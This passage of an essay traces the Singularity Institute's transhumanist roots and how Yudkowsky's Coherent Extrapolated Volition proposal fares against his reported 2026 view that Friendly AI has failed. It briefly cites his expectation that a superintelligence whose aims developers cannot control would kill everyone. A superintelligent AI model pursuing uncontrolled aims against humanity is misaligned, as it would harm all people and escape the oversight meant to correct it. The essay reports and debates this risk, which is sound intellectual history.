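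The Singularity Institute's leaders still shared the old hopes. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, listed beliefs he shared with Goertzel, including that "involuntary death is bad" and avoidable with the right technology, and that humans can be enhanced by merging with technology. An argument from ancestry is therefore accurate about the people, even eight years after the essay. The word "involuntary" also shows that the 2001 design's condition of consent was still in use as a statement of values.

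On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky debated AI online with three other veterans of the Extropians list, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer places himself in the transhumanist camp, reports that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He thinks it is nearly impossible to give present systems the aims their developers intend, because developers cannot inspect the systems' inner workings, and he expects a superintelligence built this way to kill everyone.

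The report does not mention CEV, and the reason for failure does not count against the proposal. In 2004 Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems and ranked them by difficulty. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing "something nice to do with the AI", which is the problem CEV addresses, ranked in the middle. The hardest problem was designing a framework for the goal that didn't automatically wipe out the human species. In 2026 he judges that developers are nowhere near controlling what their systems aim at. An instruction to consult humankind's idealised wishes is useless to someone who cannot get a machine to follow it, but this does not make CEV a worse account of what the machine should do.

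More, by contrast, stressed the danger of not building advanced AI. Everyone alive is dying of ageing, he said, and the technology could help. Yudkowsky, who in 2001 had wanted the Singularity in time for his grandparents, now wants an international treaty against superintelligence, with the United States and China ready to bomb data centres in countries that break it. Such a treaty would honour the wishes of people who object to any superintelligence, which CEV promised to do only if extrapolated humankind agreed.

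Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, then said, "We're not aligned." All four came out of a movement that welcomed enhancement, but they disagreed about whether to build a superintelligence that might deliver it. Much of their dispute is about facts, such as whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and CEV is supposed to remove such disagreements by working out what people would want if they knew more. It would help less if More and Yudkowsky differed in how much risk to everyone they would accept for the sake of people who are dying now.

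Some of the discussion returned to Atkins's 2004 question of whether people should improve their own brains, or merge with the machines and develop alongside them, if nobody can make a powerful AI safe. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky was still sceptical.
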